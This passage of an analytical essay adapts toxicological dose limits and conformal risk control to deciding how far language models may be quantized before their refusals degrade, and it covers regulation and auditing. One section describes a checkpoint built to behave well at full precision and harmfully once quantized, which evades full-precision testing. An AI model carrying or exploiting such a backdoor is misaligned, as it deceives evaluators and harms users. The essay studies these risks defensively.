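In the preservative example, the limit came from dividing a point of departure of 30 milligrams by 100. Toxicologists build such a divisor from uncertainty factors, one for each gap between the study and the people whom the limit should protect. EPA has four standard factors of 10. One covers differences among people, and another covers the step from animals to people. The other two apply when the animal study was short, or when even its lowest dose did harm. Assessors can also add a modifying factor of up to 10 for other weaknesses in the evidence. The result is the reference dose:

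reference dose = point of departure / (uncertainty factors × modifying factor).

More and colleagues apply the same factors whether the point of departure is a BMDL or a NOAEL.

The usual factor of 100 has a weaker scientific basis than its long use suggests. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces it to two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who chose it arbitrarily in the 1950s. It was also meant to allow for interactions between chemicals in food, but regulators had abandoned that aim by the early 1980s. A toxicologist later divided the two factors of ten that make up the 100 into smaller ones, choosing values that kept the product at 100, partly to avoid re-evaluating every chemical. Martin and colleagues conclude that the factor is an adequate allowance rather than a worst case.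 Toxicologists generally accept an added risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million, but nobody can say whether dividing by 100 achieves that level of risk.

When the data can't support a reference dose, assessors can calculate a margin of exposure, which is the point of departure divided by the amount people take in. For the preservative, it is 30 / 0.05 = 600. EFSA looks for a margin of at least 10,000 for substances that damage DNA and cause cancer (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025, *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*). This margin combines a factor of 100 for the usual differences between species and between people with another factor of 100 for uncertainty about how cancer develops and about the curve below the benchmark dose.

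Before 2005, the advice for these substances was only to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Officials couldn't use that advice to decide which substance to tackle first, but they can rank substances by margin. In *Risk characterisation methods*, a British advisory committee still applies the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle to every substance without an identifiable threshold, and uses the margin to set priorities.

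### A factor of 100, measured in bits

On the step-size scale, each bit removed doubles the dose, so dividing the dose by 100 means adding log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. Phi-3.5-mini's benchmark dose for a 10 percent rise in stereotyped answers was about 3.4 bits, so the limit would be 10 bits. Few operators use formats between 8 and 16 bits, so in practice they would have to leave the weights at 16 bits. The limit would rule out the 8-bit build, in which only 0.5 percent of the selected answers became stereotyped, and most of those changes may have been random.

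On the noise-power scale, each bit removed quadruples the dose, so the same factor adds only 3.3 bits.

| Dose scale | Limit after dividing by 10 | Limit after dividing by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits removed | 14.7 bits | 15.9 bits |
| Step size | 6.7 bits | 10.1 bits |
| Noise power | 5.1 bits | 6.7 bits |

Whether the 8-bit build passes therefore depends on a choice of scale that has nothing to do with its behaviour. EFSA's margin of 10,000 makes no sense on the step-size scale, because it would require 16.7 bits, more than the original model has.

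How much a given factor lowers the risk also depends on the shape of the curve. If harm is proportional to step size, dividing the benchmark dose by 100 cuts the extra risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, which fitted Phi's mild settings, the risk falls only to 0.4 percent. With k = 2.8, which fitted the steep part of Phi's curve, it falls below one in a million.

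A developer who can measure a risk of 0.1 percent directly, which toxicologists usually can't, should choose a small benchmark response instead of dividing the dose for a large one by a safety factor. Phi's benchmark dose for a 1 percent response was 6.55 bits, which allows the 8-bit build without a safety factor.

### Which uncertainties remain?

The factor for differences between species has no obvious equivalent when a developer tests the same build that users will run. Testing still differs from real use in other ways, because users write untested prompts, in languages the test set may not include, and hold longer conversations.

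Dividing the dose limit by a safety factor can cover some of these gaps. If rounding error pushes a refusal towards compliance, the step size at which the refusal fails is proportional to its margin over the compliant answer. If a model's refusals in Swahili have half the margin of its refusals in English, they would fail at half the step size, so one extra bit of precision would protect them. A factor of 10 would cover prompts with a tenth of the margin. The right factor depends on how much margins vary, which a developer can estimate by testing a sample of languages.

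The effect of a new context is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues found that with a 4-bit KV cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 75 percent of its refusals in conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns. Mistral-7B lost none in those conversations, although it had lost 15.2 percent of its refusals to single requests. At 2 bits, adding an instruction to behave safely cut the share of lost refusals by 35 percentage points in Mistral but raised it by 10.5 points in Qwen.

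Errors by the judge distort the response rather than the dose, so they need a different remedy. In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the rise in harmful replies was three times as large by human labels as by the machine judge's. Labelling more replies would correct that estimate, but adding bits would not. A model update changes the weights and therefore the rounding error, so a factor derived from the old version has no clear relation to the new one.

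Toxicologists also prefer measurements to default factors when they can get them. *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience* (2017) reviews how data on a particular chemical can replace the default factors of ten. For example, if people and rats clear a chemical from the blood at the same rate, assessors can reduce the part of the factor that covers differences between species in clearance.

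Such measurements take little computing time for language models. Xu and colleagues' procedure for choosing how to protect a model's KV cache takes about 35 minutes of processor time per model. It compresses one layer at a time to find where refusals are most vulnerable, then tests whether finer scales protect them. On OLMo-2-7B, a model they had not used to develop the procedure, the recommended fix prevented 97 percent of the lost refusals. On Mistral-7B it prevented only about half, leaving 7.3 percent of refusals lost, so the developer still has to test the repaired build.

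An operator can apply the principle of "as low as reasonably achievable" by weighing the losses these repairs prevent against the extra memory they need. Finer scales prevent nearly all of Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits and enlarge the compressed cache by about 3 percent, so leaving them out would be hard to justify. Phi-3.5-mini's repair enlarges the cache by 47 percent, and an operator might reasonably use 4 bits instead. Kaya's advice to use 8-bit weights where memory allows follows the same principle.

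### One figure for every model

The simplest limit would be a single number, such as "no weights or caches below 8 bits". Operators could understand it and inspectors could check it from a configuration file. But Xu and colleagues' models began to collapse at different points, from 6 bits down to 2, so a limit strict enough for the most sensitive model would rule out large memory savings on the others. A 3-bit cache, which Gemma-2-9B tolerates, is less than half the size of an 8-bit one.

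The rule would also have to name the permitted formats, since one 8-bit floating-point format cost Qwen2.5-7B almost a third of its refusals.

### A default from the spread of sensitivities

Ecologists face a similar problem when they set a limit for a chemical in a river that has hundreds of species but have data on only a few of them. They fit a distribution to the known species' sensitivities and estimate the HC5, the concentration that would harm the most sensitive 5 percent of species. *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach to Derive Ecological Threshold* explains that they divide the HC5 by an assessment factor to get a concentration they predict will have no effect.

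The same calculation is possible for the eleven models that Xu and colleagues tested. Suppose a model's sensitivity is the cache precision at which 10 percent of its refusals flip to compliance. Interpolating between the tested precisions, and putting Qwen2.5-7B at 7 bits because it collapsed somewhere between 8 and 6, gives an average of 3.6 bits and a standard deviation of 1.4. If sensitivities follow a normal distribution in bits, which is a log-normal distribution in step size, the most sensitive 5 percent of models reach 10 percent at

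3.6 + 1.645 × 1.4 = 5.9 bits or more.

The default would then be a 6-bit cache, but Qwen2.5-7B has already collapsed at 6 bits. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only eleven models, and its upper 95 percent bound is about 7.5 bits. A cautious regulator would therefore set the default at 8 bits, close to what a single limit for all models would have been.

In *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025) tested how reliable such estimates are. For each of 35 chemicals with data on more than 50 species, they drew 15 species at random, estimated the HC5, and repeated this 1,000 times. With a log-normal distribution, 95 percent of the estimates for a typical chemical fell between 0.25 and 6 times the reference value. For the worst chemical, some estimates were about 100 times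 too high. Averaging several distributions did not reduce the large errors.

A small sample of species can give a misleading estimate, as happened with aniline, an industrial chemical. Water fleas are far more sensitive to aniline than most other species, and typical estimates of its HC5 were four to eight times too high, probably because many samples contained too few water fleas. Language models could also include clusters of unusually sensitive models, but it isn't obvious how to recognise them in advance. Qwen2.5-7B was the most sensitive of the eleven models to cache compression, but Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, lost only 1.2 percent of its refusals at 3 bits.

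Protecting 95 percent of models is also a questionable aim. A river may survive losing a few species, but if one of the unprotected models has half the users, the default leaves half the users unprotected. A regulator could weight each model by its use, but the result would then depend mostly on a few popular models, which the regulator might as well test directly.

### Approving each build against its original

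Kaya concludes that each build must be compared with its original, because neither the number of bits nor the loss of likelihood predicted which builds would change. Kaya tested for equivalence with a margin of ±5 percentage points.

The 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B passed this test with a forced start when the machine judge labeled the replies. The 90 percent intervals ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points for Llama and from −3.6 to +0.4 for Qwen3. Human labels were available for fewer replies and gave wider intervals, from −9.1 to +10.7 points for Llama and from −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen3, so neither build passed. Llama's 4-bit build also shifted by 10 points on jailbreak prompts. An approval's reliability therefore depends on the labels and the range of prompts used in the test.

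A margin of 5 points would also be too generous for serious harms. If the regulator cares only about increases, and the builds are in fact equally safe, the number of prompts that gives an 80 percent chance of approval is roughly

n = 6.2 × f / margin²,

where f is the share of answers that flip. With f at 18 percent, as in Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, a 5-point margin needs about 450 prompts and a 1-point margin about 11,000. The developer also has to test harmless requests.

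Individual approval is the most accurate form of limit, but someone has to pay for each test, and volunteers make many of the copies that people download. A default could instead let anyone serve a model at 8 bits in a named format, and allow fewer bits only if that exact build has passed a comparison. This resembles replacing a default uncertainty factor with measured data, and it gives anyone who wants a smaller copy a reason to test it.

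### Choosing a setting without fitting a curve

A rival method, conformal risk control, skips the dose-response curve and chooses a setting directly from a set of test cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, order the settings from risky to cautious and pick the riskiest one that satisfies

(total loss on the n test cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest acceptable average loss and B is the largest possible loss on a single case. If the loss is 1 when a quantized copy fulfils a request that the baseline refused, and 0 otherwise, then B is 1. With 1,000 prompts and α at 2 percent, the developer can choose the lowest precision with no more than 19 such failures. Adding B counts the next, unseen request as a failure, which corrects for chance variation in the sample.

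The expected loss on the next request is then at most α, whatever the shape of the curve. The proof assumes that the next request is exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them, and that the loss on each request never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

Quantized models violate the second assumption, since a request that succeeds at 8 bits may fail at 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the actual risk can then exceed α by almost any amount. They fix this by counting a request as a failure at a given precision if it fails there or at any higher precision. This restores the guarantee but counts random flips more than once, so it may rule out safe builds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead extends the guarantee to procedures whose choice changes little when one test case is added.

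The guarantee is also an average over possible test sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could choose a setting that exceeds α. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, used a stricter version with a known chance of error. They studied eviction, which saves memory by discarding part of the KV cache instead of rounding it. A request counted as degraded if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was more than 0.1 lower than with the full cache. They wanted 95 percent confidence that no more than 5 percent of requests were degraded.

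The procedure starts by keeping 80 percent of the cache and lowers that share in steps of 5 percentage points. At each step it allows at most 47 degraded requests out of 1,200, or 3.9 percent, because a higher count could too easily come from a true rate of 5 percent. It stops at the first failure and returns the last setting that passed, or the full cache if none did. Stopping this way controls the error even if the risk falls and rises again.

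With Llama-3.1-8B and one eviction method, the procedure allowed the operator to discard a quarter of the cache on LongBench, a varied set of long-text tasks. It allowed none of the compressed settings on RULER, a more artificial test with 32,000 tokens. The guarantee covers an equal mix of the tested tasks, so an operator whose users mostly do one of them would need new data.

Developers have started to apply such methods to quantization, though not yet to refusals. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) chooses among quantized copies of a model while limiting how far performance falls below that of full precision. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) names the rate of safety violations as a loss that its method could control. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) covers models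 that decline to answer when they are uncertain, and recommends calibrating them at the precision they will run at. Three models recalibrated this way kept their risk below 10 percent at every precision, but the share of questions answered was 9.3 percentage points lower at 4 bits than at 16 for Qwen, and 7.7 points lower for Llama.

This method has clear advantages over a benchmark dose for choosing among a few existing builds, because it needs no dose scale and still works when there are sudden collapses that smooth curves fail to fit. A curve is more useful for planning which builds to make, comparing models, and predicting the effect of combined settings. Both methods need thousands of independent prompts to rule out a rare harm.

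### The number of hazardous requests

Harm depends on both the response rate and the number of hazardous requests that reach the model, so limiting the response rate alone doesn't limit harm. If a regulator wants no service to add more than ten harmful answers a day, the largest acceptable rise in a service's response rate is ten divided by the number of hazardous requests it receives that day. The acceptable rise therefore varies enormously between services.

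| Requests a day | Hazardous share | Hazardous requests a day | Largest acceptable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 points |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Any |

By this rule, a popular general chatbot might need 8-bit weights, while a company's internal coding assistant could use 4-bit weights. An operator could also reduce the exposure instead of the dose. A filter that stops 90 percent of hazardous requests before they reach the model allows a rise ten times as large, if the requests it misses are no more likely to succeed than the others.

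The last row is misleading for models that people download. Ten thousand laptops handling a thousand requests each would match the total for the service in the first row, yet no single user would exceed a per-operator limit. For downloadable copies, the limit has to reflect the total use of the build, which its maker may not know. Requests also differ in severity. One extra answer that gives real help with a weapon could outweigh thousands of answers that contain stereotypes, so a single count of harmful answers can't serve as the target.

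### When the user or an attacker chooses

A limit on deployment settings can protect people who use ordinary copies of a model in good faith, along with anyone who could be harmed by answers those copies should not give. It can't stop people who deliberately seek harmful answers, just as limits on food additives can't stop someone from deliberately poisoning food.

A more serious problem is that the model's supplier may be the attacker. Kaya cites work showing that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. A benchmark dose derived from models without this tampering doesn't predict how such a checkpoint will behave, and the checkpoint would pass a test run at full precision. Uncertainty factors don't help, because the attacker can design the model to misbehave at whatever precision the limit allows.

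Approving the exact build is a better defence. The tester runs the test prompts on the quantized file itself and publishes the file's cryptographic fingerprint, so users can check they have the same file. The test would catch a copy that has broadly lost its refusals, but could miss one that misbehaves only on a narrow subject the prompts don't cover. Users also need to know who made the original.

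### What the law covers

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, changing a deployment setting could count as a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes one takes on the provider's duties. A provider that assessed the 4-bit version from the start would not have made a modification. If a company quantized the system later, whether that counted would depend on whether it affected compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness, which the company could find out only by testing.

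General-purpose models come under separate rules. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits takes a tiny fraction of that. A company could therefore publish a 4-bit copy that had lost most of its refusals without becoming its provider, because the criterion depends on the computing power a change uses rather than its effect.

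The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of the deployed configuration. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should match their evaluations to the expected context of use, such as the tools and surrounding software. Numerical precision and cache format arguably belong to that context too. But most of the evidence on quantization comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are far too small for the chapter to cover.

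California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't include a lower-precision version. The Act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes small models.

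### Could an outsider check?

A rule about settings can be enforced only if the settings are disclosed or can be detected. Because bit counts alone can mislead, a useful disclosure would name the format and group size of the weights, the cache format, the temperature range, and the rule for accepting drafted tokens. It would also identify the build on which the developer ran its safety tests.

An auditor who has the original weights can send the same prompts to a hosted service and to a private copy of the model. Even an unmodified model can vary its replies at a temperature of zero, so the auditor has to compare many replies statistically instead of checking for identical text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* and found that replies from 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models were distributed differently from those generated with Meta's published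 weights.

Such a test can show that something differs, but not which setting is responsible or whether the service is less safe. To check safety, the auditor has to send harmful prompts and measure refusals, and a filter in front of the model may hide what the model itself would do. Outsiders can't run the original version of a closed model themselves, so they depend on the developer for a baseline or can only watch for changes over time.

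Operators can't count on their dashboards to show when a setting has made a model less safe. Xu and colleagues ran speculative decoding with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model and compressed its cache to 4 bits. The model's refusal rate fell from 63.2 percent to zero, while the speed and the share of draft tokens accepted still looked normal.
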